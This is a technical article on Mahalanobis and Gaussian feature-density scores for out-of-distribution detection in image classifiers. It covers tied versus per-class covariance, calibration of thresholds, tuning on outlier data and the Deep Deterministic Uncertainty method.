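# Covariance estimates, feature normalization and layer choice in Gaussian feature-density scores

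## How a Gaussian fitted to a network's features scores unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Inputs from the same distribution are called in-distribution (ID). Ordinary classifiers need this check because they assign every input to one of the classes they were trained on. A network trained to sort pictures into ten kinds of object will assign one of the ten even to an X-ray or a page of text. Feature-density methods add the check after training, without changing the network. They record the network's internal activations on the training data, fit one or more Gaussian distributions to them, and measure how far a new input's activations are from those distributions. If the distance is large, the system can abstain or ask a person.

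### Feature vectors and the softmax

Each layer of a neural network forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer's outputs for one input, called activations, form a feature vector. The penultimate layer is the last one before the class scores, and its feature vector typically has hundreds of entries. The network computes one score per class, $f_1,\dots,f_K$, from that vector, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

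A classifier's largest softmax probability can be high even on inputs that resemble nothing in its training set. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%. Real digits tended to get even higher values, so the probability was still somewhat useful for ranking inputs, but it was badly wrong as a direct measure of confidence.

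Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this high confidence comes partly from the network's architecture. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the class scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, then past some value of $\alpha$ the point $\alpha x$ stays in one region, so every class score changes at a constant rate. For almost every $x$, under a mild condition on the weights, the gap between one class's score and all the others grows without limit. The softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so the top probability tends to 1. The theorem needs an unbounded input space, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1,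 as Hein and colleagues point out. For images, the evidence comes from experiments like the one with noise.

Along the same ray, the feature vector's distance from the training vectors grows as the softmax probability approaches 1. The class scores are a linear function of the penultimate feature vector, plus a constant, so the gaps between them can grow without limit only if the vector's length does too, which takes it ever farther from the training vectors. However, an unfamiliar input will get a small distance if its feature vector lies near the training vectors of some class, and no score computed from that layer's distances alone will detect it.

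### The Gaussian density and the Mahalanobis score

Write $z$ for a feature vector with $d$ entries. The class mean $\mu_c$ is the average of the feature vectors of the training inputs with label $c$. The covariance $\Sigma$ is a $d\times d$ matrix that describes the spread around the mean: its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record how pairs of features vary together. A Gaussian with this mean and covariance has the log density

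$$\log p(z\mid c) = -\tfrac12 (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c) \;-\; \tfrac12\log\det\Sigma \;-\; \tfrac d2\log 2\pi .$$

Only the first term depends on $z$. As the Gaussian spreads over more volume, the determinant in the second term grows and the Gaussian's peak gets lower. The third term is a constant.

If all classes share one covariance, the second and third terms are the same for every class and every input, so ranking inputs by the log density of their closest class gives the same order as ranking them by the quadratic term alone. If each class has its own covariance, the log-determinant varies by class, so dropping it changes the score and can change which class fits an input best.

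The quadratic part, taken for the nearest class, is the Mahalanobis score:

$$M(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

The Gaussian feature-density score became a standard detector for neural networks through *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018). Lee and colleagues pooled one covariance over all classes and based their argument for this choice on the form of the softmax.

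Here a larger score always means a less familiar input. Many papers, including Lee and colleagues', report the negative as a confidence score, which should be high on familiar inputs. Both versions carry the same information, but a reader who overlooks the sign can easily misread a plot. Some texts take the square root, which doesn't change the order of inputs, and call that the Mahalanobis distance.

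### What the inverse covariance does

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ is easier to understand in the covariance's own axes. Any covariance matrix has $d$ perpendicular directions $u_1,\dots,u_d$, its eigenvectors, along which the data vary without correlation. The variance along $u_i$ is the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. In these axes, the eigenbasis, the inverse covariance simply divides by each variance, and the squared distance to a mean $\mu$ becomes

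$$(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\big(u_i^\top (z-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Each numerator is the squared deviation along one direction. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) use this form in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* to stress that directions with small variance get the largest weights.

A two-dimensional example shows how strong the effect is. A Gaussian centered at the origin has variance 4 along the horizontal axis and 0.04 along the vertical, so its standard deviations are 2 and 0.2. Point A at $(1,0)$ and point B at $(0,1)$ are both at Euclidean distance 1 from the mean, but the score of A is $1^2/4=0.25$ and the score of B is $1^2/0.04=25$. If the data follow this Gaussian, about 88% of them score higher than A, and only about four in a million score higher than B.

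There is another way to arrive at the same numbers. Whitening is a linear map that gives the data unit variance in every direction and removes their correlations. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, characterise the matrices $W$ that do this by the condition $W^\top W=\Sigma^{-1}$. Substituting it into the ordinary squared distance between the whitened points gives

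$$\lVert Wz-W\mu\rVert^2=(z-\mu)^\top W^\top W(z-\mu)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

So the Mahalanobis score is the squared Euclidean distance to the nearest mean after whitening. In the example, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation whitens the data and moves A to $(0.5,0)$ and B to $(0,5)$, whose squared lengths are again 0.25 and 25. Infinitely many matrices whiten the data, since whitened data stay white when rotated, but they all give the same score because rotation preserves lengths.

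Dividing by variance also matters on real networks. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to test whether distances could pick out photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. A random SVHN image got a larger Mahalanobis score than a random CIFAR-10 image 93.9% of the time, compared with 89.3% for Euclidean distance from the mean.

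### Two kinds of unfamiliar input

House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in both content and appearance. A change in the appearance of inputs whose classes stay the same is called covariate shift. Semantic novelty means that the input belongs to a class absent from training. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) illustrates both with a vehicle's vision system that has learned to recognise cars by day. A car at night is an example of covariate shift, and a bicycle is an example of semantic novelty.

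The right response also differs. Every label the network could give the bicycle is wrong, which is why the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) says a model should make no prediction on such inputs. The car at night still has a correct label, and the network may well predict it, though less reliably than by day. A detector that flags every night-time image would therefore discard many correct predictions. Test sets often mix new content with new image statistics. Wang and colleagues note that scene photographs from the Places dataset, a common test for networks trained on the object photographs of ImageNet, differ in both ways. A good result on such a set doesn't show which difference the score responded to.

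Unfamiliar inputs are also harder to detect when they closely resemble the training classes (near-OOD) than when they hardly do (far-OOD). Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the softmax probability of a grammatical tagger trained on newspaper text separated that text fairly well from tweets (80%, where 50% is chance) but barely from weblogs (61%), whose style is closer to newspaper prose.

### Measuring detection

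The percentages in the last two examples are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input scores as less familiar than a random ID input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. It requires no threshold, and it is the same whether a paper uses a score or its negative, as long as the comparison is reversed too.

A system in use needs a threshold, and the second common measure, FPR95, fixes one. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. The name stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". These papers usually count ID inputs as the positives, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts.

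AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reports a softmax baseline for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on crops of ImageNet pictures. Its AUROC was 95.3%, but its FPR95 was 34.7%, so more than a third of the foreign images passed at the usual threshold. In Lee and colleagues' house-number test, replacing the softmax score with the plain Mahalanobis score raised AUROC by four points, from 89.9% to 93.9%, and lowered FPR95 by 22 points, from 67.5% to 45.5%.

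Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. If 10 in 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector with an FPR95 of 45.5% will flag about 50 familiar inputs and 5 or 6 unfamiliar ones, so a person reviewing the flagged inputs will mostly see familiar ones.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold is usually set by scoring held-out ID data and choosing a value that lets a given share of them pass. If the features were exactly Gaussian, the squared distance to the true mean would follow a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, and one could read the threshold from a table, but real features are not Gaussian enough for that.

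*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives the conformal form of the threshold rule, which corrects for the finite sample size. The threshold is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil$-th smallest of $N$ held-out scores, where $\alpha$ is the largest acceptable share of familiar inputs to flag. With 999 scores and $\alpha=0.05$, that is the 950th smallest. A new input from the same distribution as the held-out data then scores at or below the threshold with probability at least 95%. This holds even if the features are not Gaussian.

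The threshold has to be set on held-out data. The average squared distance from the training vectors to their own class means, measured with the pooled covariance of those same vectors, is exactly the feature dimension $d$, however badly the Gaussian describes new data. A threshold set on training scores therefore tends to be too low and flags too many familiar inputs. Sequential data need further care because neighbouring frames of a recording are nearly identical. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which uses Mahalanobis distances to monitor robots for failures, leaves a frame's whole trajectory out of the reference data when computing that frame's calibration score.

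The procedure controls the rate of false alarms but not the share of unfamiliar inputs that get through, because the calculation uses no unfamiliar inputs. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) makes this limit explicit for a different membership score. In its simulations, with a target of 5%, between 4.9% and 5.2% of familiar points fell outside the threshold. The threshold excluded between 93.6% and 99.8% of outside points, depending on the setting. That share can be far lower on real data, as it was for the house numbers.

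Once the threshold is set, the system acts on the network's output if the score is below it and otherwise defers to a fallback. Hein and colleagues mention a doctor who checks the diagnosis, or a car that switches to redundant sensors. In robotics, *TimelyDAgger* (2026) uses a feature-space residual, which is the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the familiar data and is related to the Mahalanobis score. An expert takes over when the residual exceeds a threshold set on successful runs, and the method then adjusts the threshold using feedback on the interventions.

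The method requires three choices: how to estimate the covariance, whether to rescale the feature vectors before fitting, and which layer to take them from. Among errors in the covariance estimate, those in the small eigenvalues distort the score most. These choices matter a good deal, since Janiak and colleagues found that the same Mahalanobis detector can work well on one pretrained network and fail on another.

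## The 2018 detector: one covariance shared by all classes

Lee and colleagues wanted a detector that would work on any trained classifier without retraining it. They fitted one Gaussian per class to the network's feature vectors and gave all the Gaussians the same covariance matrix. This tied covariance is a strong restriction because it assumes that every class spreads around its mean in the same directions and by the same amounts. They justified this assumption with a textbook result about the softmax.

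### Why Gaussians with a tied covariance give a softmax

Suppose the feature vectors of class $c$ follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and a share $\pi_c$ of all inputs belongs to that class. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an input with feature vector $z$ belongs to class $c$:

$$p(c\mid z)=\frac{\pi_c\,p(z\mid c)}{\sum_k \pi_k\,p(z\mid k)} .$$

The quadratic term inside each Gaussian expands to

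$$(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)=z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z-2\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z+\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c .$$

The first part, $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$, is the same for every class. So is the log-determinant, since all classes share $\Sigma$. Both therefore contribute the same factor to the numerator and to every term of the denominator, and they cancel. What remains is

$$p(c\mid z)=\frac{\exp(w_c^\top z+b_c)}{\sum_k\exp(w_k^\top z+b_k)},\qquad w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c,\qquad b_c=-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log\pi_c .$$

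This is a softmax over class scores that are linear in $z$, which is what the last layer of an ordinary classifier computes. The boundary between any two classes is therefore flat (NYU lecture slides). If each class had its own covariance, the term $z^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}z$ would differ between classes and not cancel, so the scores would be quadratic in $z$. Because the shared-covariance model matches the network's last layer, Lee and colleagues inferred that the features of a trained softmax classifier might follow Gaussians of this kind.

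### Why a working softmax doesn't show that the features are Gaussian

The derivation only runs in one direction. Lecture notes from Stanford give a simple counterexample with two classes and a single feature $x$ that is a count, such as the number of calls in an hour. In class 0 the count follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda_0$, and in class 1 it follows one with mean $\lambda_1$. The Poisson probability of $x$ is $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^x/x!$. The factorial cancels when we divide one class by the other, so

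$$\log\frac{p(1\mid x)}{p(0\mid x)}=x\log\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0}-(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)+\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}.$$

The score is again linear in $x$, and a softmax fits these data perfectly although neither class is Gaussian.

More generally, the joint distribution of features and classes is the product $p(c\mid z)\,p(z)$. Training a softmax classifier fits only the first factor, which is compatible with any density $p(z)$. OOD detection needs the second factor, because an input is unfamiliar when $p(z)$ is small. For example, suppose two Gaussian classes in one dimension have means $-1$ and $1$, variance 1 and equal shares. The log-odds are $2x$, so at $x=10$ the softmax gives the class with mean $1$ a probability of almost exactly 1. But the squared distance to the nearer mean is 81, and hardly any member of either class would lie that far out. A different density could make $x=10$ common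 and leave the softmax probabilities the same at every $x$.

As experimental support, Lee and colleagues also assigned each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance and compared the accuracy with that of the softmax. On a 34-layer ResNet, a widely used image network, the two were nearly equal, with 94.13% for the distance and 93.61% for the softmax on CIFAR-10, and 77.86% and 78.08% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. On a 100-layer DenseNet, another common design, the distance was more than three points less accurate on CIFAR-100 (74.01% against 77.64%). With an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet, it was a little over five points less accurate. High accuracy means that the fitted means and covariance put the class boundaries in about the right place. It is weak evidence that the density is right far from those boundaries, which is what detection depends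 on.

In their supplement, Lee and colleagues give the conditions that must hold if a softmax layer is the posterior of the tied Gaussians: the class means must satisfy $\mu_c=\Sigma w_c$, and the biases must satisfy a matching condition. If the measured means and covariance met these conditions, both classifiers would make identical decisions, so the accuracy gaps on the DenseNet show that the conditions did not hold there.

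Kamoi and Kobayashi call the shared covariance implausible. The last layer takes inner products of feature vectors with class weights, so a vector's direction largely decides its class, and each class tends to stretch outward from the origin along its own direction. Classes that stretch in different directions can't share a covariance. They also fitted a single Gaussian to all CIFAR-10 training features without using the labels. Its AUROC against SVHN house numbers was 93.92%, the same as the class-based score's. The detector's good results are therefore weak evidence for the assumption that motivated it.

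### Estimating the means and the tied covariance

Let $N_c$ be the number of training inputs with label $c$ and $N$ the total. The estimates are

$$\hat\mu_c=\frac1{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}z_i,\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\hat\mu_c)(z_i-\hat\mu_c)^\top .$$

These are the maximum-likelihood values, meaning that no other means and shared covariance make the training features more probable under the model. If $\hat\Sigma_c$ stands for the covariance of class $c$ alone, the inner sum equals $N_c\hat\Sigma_c$, and therefore

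$$\hat\Sigma=\sum_c\frac{N_c}{N}\,\hat\Sigma_c .$$

The tied covariance is the average of the class covariances, weighted by class size. When classes differ in both size and spread, the large ones dominate. For example, if a feature has variance 1 in a class of 900 images and variance 9 in a class of 100, the pooled variance is $0.9\cdot1+0.1\cdot9=1.8$. The average score is then $1/1.8\approx0.56$ in the large class and $9/1.8=5$ in the small one. Most of the familiar images that a single threshold wrongly flags will therefore come from the small class.

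Pooling the classes makes the covariance far easier to estimate. The penultimate layer of the ResNet has 512 features, and CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. After subtracting their mean, 500 vectors span at most 499 dimensions, so the covariance of one class has no inverse and the Mahalanobis distance is undefined. The shared estimate uses all 50,000 images. Lee and colleagues don't give this as their reason, and one conference reviewer complained that nothing in the paper justified using the same covariance for every class.

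They did test how well the detector works with poor training data, by training ResNets on smaller parts of CIFAR-10 and on versions in which some images had random labels. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC stayed high in these conditions, while softmax-based detectors got worse. Another reviewer thought the comparison unfair, because a network trained on little data predicts badly, and that alone will make its softmax confidence worse.

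A shared covariance also lets one add a class later with little computation, by computing the new class's mean and updating $\hat\Sigma$. When a class is added to $C$ existing classes, the paper's update rule gives it a weight of $1/(C+1)$, regardless of how many images it has. This matches the pooled estimator only if the new class has as many images as the average existing class.

### The full algorithm

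The complete detector uses several layers. A convolutional network like ResNet or DenseNet consists of blocks, and each block outputs a stack of feature maps, one per channel. Each map records how strongly some pattern is present at every position in the image. Lee and colleagues replace every map in a block's output with its average over all positions, so a stack of $F$ maps with height $H$ and width $W$ becomes a vector with $F$ entries.

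The paper describes this average pooling as a way to save computation, but it also makes the covariance matrix much smaller. With 64 maps of 32 by 32 positions, the unpooled vector would have 65,536 entries and its covariance matrix more than four billion. After pooling, the covariance matrix is 64 by 64. However, the pooled vector no longer records where in the image a pattern occurred.

For each chosen layer $\ell$, the algorithm finds the nearest class mean $\hat c$ under that layer's covariance and then slightly changes the image so that it moves closer to that mean:

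$$\hat x = x-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x M_\ell(x)\big),$$

where $M_\ell(x)$ is the squared distance to $\hat c$ in layer $\ell$. The gradient $\nabla_x M_\ell$ shows how the distance responds to each pixel, and every pixel moves by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that reduces it. The algorithm then feeds $\hat x$ through the network and records the new distance to the nearest class mean.

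This change lowers the distance for every input, familiar or not. For small $\varepsilon$, the distance falls by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so the change helps to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs when the familiar ones tend to have larger gradients. Lee and colleagues report that the step improves separation but don't explain why, which a reviewer criticised. The idea comes from ODIN, a detector that Liang and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. ODIN changes the image to raise the top softmax probability, and it also divides the class scores by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. The Mahalanobis version computes a separate change for each layer, so it needs an additional backward and forward pass per layer.

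The final score is a weighted sum over layers, $\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell M_\ell(\hat x)$. Logistic regression sets the weights. It takes the layer scores of inputs that are already labelled as familiar or unfamiliar and models the probability of being unfamiliar as

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\beta-\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell M_\ell\big)} ,$$

choosing $\beta$ and the $\alpha_\ell$ to fit the labels as well as possible. A layer that doesn't separate the two groups should end up with a weight near zero. The sum treats each layer's distance separately, so it can miss combinations of features that are unusual only across layers, which would take a joint model of the layers to catch.

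### Detection from block to block

Lee and colleagues included early layers because of a plot of AUROC by block for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. The plot covers four kinds of unfamiliar input: TinyImageNet (a subset of ImageNet), LSUN (photographs of scenes), SVHN, and adversarial images made with DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change that makes a classifier err. Scores from early blocks often did better than those from the last block, and Lee and colleagues name TinyImageNet, LSUN and DeepFool as examples. They think low-level features carry more information specific to the input.

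The plot doesn't give exact values, but on Lee and colleagues' conference poster the vertical axis runs from 60% to 100% for TinyImageNet and LSUN and starts at 30% for SVHN and DeepFool. This suggests that some blocks did very badly on the last two. If so, the choice of layer matters a great deal, and the best choice depends on the test set. One reviewer doubted that a Gaussian could describe any layers except the deepest, and the paper doesn't test this. Good detection at an early block doesn't show that a Gaussian fits the features there, since a poorly fitting Gaussian can still rank inputs usefully.

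### What each part contributed

Lee and colleagues used the ResNet to measure the effect of the detector's parts, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data. The detection rate in this table is the share of SVHN images rejected when the threshold accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, or 100% minus FPR95.

| Detector | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 32.47% | 89.88% |
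| ODIN | 86.55% | 96.65% |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer only | 54.51% | 93.92% |
| with input perturbation | 92.26% | 98.30% |
| with the sum over layers | 91.45% | 98.37% |
| with both | 96.42% | 99.14% |

The plain score beats the softmax probability, but its detection rate is 32 points below ODIN's. Either addition alone raises the rate by about 37 points, which puts it ahead of ODIN. Using both adds only another four or five points, so much of their benefit overlaps. The Gaussian score by itself therefore doesn't explain why the 2018 detector beat ODIN, the best method of its day. Lee and colleagues also tuned both additions using examples from the dataset they were trying to detect.

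Lee and colleagues also tried to defeat the detector by generating images that minimize the Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class. The images looked like random noise, but the classifier assigned them to that class. The detector still separated them from real CIFAR-10 photographs better than the softmax and ODIN did, even when the attack targeted every block rather than only the penultimate layer. They particularly credit the input perturbation for this. The test is useful, but it doesn't show that other attacks would fail.

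### Tuning on the inputs to be detected

For each pair of datasets, Lee and colleagues used a validation set of 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar images to fit the layer weights and to pick $\varepsilon$ from eleven values between 0 and 0.2. When the test was on SVHN, the unfamiliar validation images came from SVHN too. A reviewer objected that if one knows what the unfamiliar inputs look like, the task becomes ordinary two-class classification. ODIN's evaluation had the same problem, so the comparison between the two was fair, but neither result measures how well the detector would do on inputs nobody had anticipated.

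Lee and colleagues had already partly addressed this in the paper's second set of experiments. They replaced the unfamiliar validation images with adversarial versions of familiar ones, so that tuning requires no outside data. They made these versions with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step, changing every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error.

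Across 18 combinations of network, training set and test set, the detection rate changed by less than five points in 13. On the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, for instance, it went from 90.8% to 89.6% on SVHN and stayed at 97.2% on LSUN. In the other five it fell by 20 points or more:

| Network and training set | Unfamiliar set | Tuned on that set | Tuned on FGSM | ODIN, tuned on that set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
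| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 82.5% | 62.2% | 70.6% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9% | 41.9% | 62.7% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 90.9% | 70.3% | 49.2% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% | 45.6% |

The FGSM-tuned detector beat an FGSM-tuned ODIN in all 18 combinations, in both detection rate and AUROC. Lee and colleagues say it also outperforms an ODIN tuned on the unfamiliar data. By detection rate, this holds in 15 combinations but not in the other three, which all use SVHN as the unfamiliar set.

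Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned the original detector on real images from SVHN and tested it on other datasets. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC on LSUN dropped from 98.2% to 43.4%, so the detector ranked scene photographs as *more* familiar than the training classes more often than not. One possible cause is that logistic regression can give a layer a negative weight if that fits the tuning data. When tuned on LSUN and tested on SVHN, the detector kept an AUROC of 92.5%. With FGSM tuning, Lee and colleagues had still reached 82.3% for CIFAR-100 against LSUN.

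These results suggest that tuning on FGSM adversarial images is a reasonable but incomplete substitute for tuning on unfamiliar data. Adversarial images were a better stand-in for scene photographs than house numbers were, and on most pairs using them reduced performance only slightly. But the losses were largest for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, which one couldn't have predicted without unfamiliar data.

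### What later work kept and dropped

Later software mostly keeps the Gaussian score and treats the additions as optional. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis*, from a library of OOD detectors, computes a centre for each class and one shared covariance, and perturbs the input only if the user sets a positive $\varepsilon$. The library's version for several layers, *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mmahalanobis*, doesn't support the perturbation, and users set the layer weights by hand instead of fitting them with logistic regression. AWS Fortuna's *Source code for fortuna.ood_detection.mahalanobis* also uses class means and a shared covariance, and gives last-layer features as an example input. Another library, detectors, pools the class-centred features as in 2018 but lets users choose how to estimate the covariance. The options include shrinkage, which mixes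 the estimate with a simpler matrix so that it can be inverted stably.

Other work dropped the tied covariance. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the method to agents that learn to act by trial and error, treating each possible action as a class. It keeps the distance to the nearest class but estimates a separate covariance for every action. It replaces the logistic regression with a statistical test based on the chi-squared distribution, which needs no unfamiliar examples. If the features are perfectly Gaussian, the distance to the input's own class follows that distribution. The distance to the nearest class is never larger and may be smaller, so the test would flag at most the intended share of familiar inputs.

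## Deep Deterministic Uncertainty: a separate covariance for each class

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) gives every class its own covariance. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* as an alternative to an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement signals uncertainty. DDU takes less computation because it needs only one network. Like Lee and colleagues' method, it fits one Gaussian per class, but it omits the input perturbation, the sum over layers and the tuning on unfamiliar data.

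*Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) had already fitted separate class covariances to network features before Deep Deterministic Uncertainty did. It points out that using a tied covariance corresponds to linear discriminant analysis, and using separate ones to quadratic discriminant analysis.

### The density and its covariance

DDU takes feature vectors from the last convolutional layer and models their density as a mixture:

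$$q(z)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal N(z;\hat\mu_c,\hat\Sigma_c),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of training inputs in class $c$. The covariance $\hat\Sigma_c$ comes from the images of class $c$ alone. The algorithm divides by $N_c-1$ instead of $N_c$, which hardly matters with hundreds of images.

The score is $-\log q(z)$. With hundreds of features, one class's term in the sum is usually far larger than the others, and then

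$$-2\log q(z)\approx\min_c\Big[(z-\hat\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\hat\mu_c)+\log\det\hat\Sigma_c-2\log\pi_c\Big]+\text{const}.$$

The published algorithm adds nothing to the diagonal of $\hat\Sigma_c$, but working code may have to, because the formula needs the matrix's inverse. Fortuna includes a version of DDU, adapted from the original code, that adds a small number $\varepsilon$ to every diagonal entry. It tries zero first, then the smallest positive double-precision number, then the powers of ten from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-1}$. It stops at the first value for which the log densities at the class means are valid numbers, and uses that value for all classes.

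This procedure checks whether the calculation runs but doesn't check whether the density is sensible. Suppose a class has no variance in some direction, and a new input deviates from the class mean by 0.1 in that direction. With $\varepsilon=10^{-10}$ the deviation adds $10^8$ to the squared distance, and with $\varepsilon=0.1$ it adds 0.1. The score for such a class therefore depends heavily on $\varepsilon$, which was not chosen for its effect on detection.

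### What the log-determinant changes

With separate covariances the log-determinant no longer cancels between classes, and it acts as a penalty on broad classes, whose density is spread thinly.

In one dimension, let class A have mean 0 and variance 1, and class B mean 10 and variance 9. If the classes are equally large, the tied variance is 5. With the tied variance, a test point at 4 has squared distances of $16/5=3.2$ to A and $36/5=7.2$ to B, so it is nearer to A. With separate variances, the squared distances are $16/1=16$ and $36/9=4$, so it is nearer to B. Adding the log-determinants, $\ln 1=0$ and $\ln 9\approx2.2$, gives 16 for A and 6.2 for B, so B still has the smaller total. The table adds two more test points.

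| Test point | Tied distance (A, B) | Per-class distance (A, B) | Per-class with log-determinant (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 3.2, 39.2 | 16.0, 21.8 | 16.0, 24.0 |
| 2.7 | 1.5, 10.7 | 7.3, 5.9 | 7.3, 8.1 |
| 4 | 3.2, 7.2 | 16.0, 4.0 | 16.0, 6.2 |

The tied score is 3.2 at both −4 and 4, but separate variances distinguish the two points. The point −4 is four standard deviations from the mean of A and even further from the mean of B, while 4 is only two standard deviations from the mean of B. At 2.7, B is nearer in standard deviations, but A is more probable once the log-determinant is included. Between the two means, the log-determinant changes the class only from 2.5 to about 2.8.

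In one dimension the log-determinant is a small correction, but it grows with the number of features because it is the sum of the logarithms of all the eigenvalues. For example, two classes might have 640 features and the same mean, with variance 1 in every direction for the tight class and 1.1 for the broad one. A typical member of the tight class has a squared distance of 640 under its own covariance and $640/1.1\approx582$ under the broad one. By distance alone, nearly every member of the tight class would fit the broad class better. Adding the broad class's log-determinant, $640\ln 1.1\approx61$, raises its total to 643, compared with 640 for the tight class, so the typical member fits the tight class slightly better.

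Fitting separate covariances and then comparing plain Mahalanobis distances therefore favours the broad classes, which can also make unfamiliar inputs look acceptable. Keeping the log-determinant creates a different problem. A typical member of the broad class scores $640+61=701$, against 640 for the tight class. That gap of 61 is large compared with the variation in distances within a class, which has a standard deviation of only about 36, so a single density threshold will flag many more familiar inputs from broad classes. Separate thresholds per class would reduce this, but each would be set from less data.

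### Counting parameters and images

A covariance matrix is symmetric, so with $d$ features it has $d(d+1)/2$ free entries. The main network in the DDU experiments, a Wide-ResNet-28-10, has 640 features, so each matrix has 205,120 free entries. A tied covariance uses one matrix for all classes. Separate covariances use one per class, which takes about 2.1 million entries for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 20.5 million for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100.

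CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, enough for $\hat\Sigma_c$ to have full rank, meaning positive variance in all 640 directions. CIFAR-100 has 500 per class, so the rank is at most 499. At least 141 directions then have an estimated variance of exactly zero, and the matrix has no inverse, as with Lee and colleagues' ResNet features.

A full-rank covariance estimate can still be inaccurate. If the features of a class were exactly Gaussian, a covariance estimated from 5,000 images would give new members of the class an average squared distance of about 734, compared with 640 for the training images. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest setting the density threshold at the 99% quantile of the training data. In this idealised case, a threshold that 99% of the class's training images pass would reject about 60% of its new images. With a tied covariance estimated from all 50,000 images, it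 would reject about 2%. AUROC can hide this problem completely, because the inputs may still be ranked well. Setting the threshold on held-out data avoids the problem.

When the covariance is singular and the 500 vectors span the full 499 dimensions, every one of them has the same squared Mahalanobis distance to the class mean within that subspace, $499^2/500\approx498$, so the estimated Gaussian doesn't distinguish typical training images from odd ones. A new image of the same class will almost certainly have some component outside the subspace, where the variance is zero or whatever $\varepsilon$ the code has added. The score therefore mostly measures how far an input lies from the subspace of each class's training images. This can still be useful for detection, but it is no longer a density in any ordinary sense.

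An experiment in the DDU preprint seems to show the effect of moving from fewer to more images per class than features. Mukhoti and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet, which normally has 512 features, on parts of Dirty-MNIST, a set of 120,000 handwritten digits, half of them deliberately ambiguous. The average log density of test images was about $-2.7\times10^{14}$ with 1% of the data, $-7.9\times10^{13}$ with 2%, and $-1{,}279$ with 10%. They interpret the rise as uncertainty shrinking as the network is trained on more data. However, each of the ten classes has roughly 120, 240 and 1,200 images at these sizes, so the average changes by more than ten orders of magnitude just when the classes come to have more images than there are features. Singular covariances are a likely cause of the extreme values, and uncertainty about the digits probably explains little of the jump.

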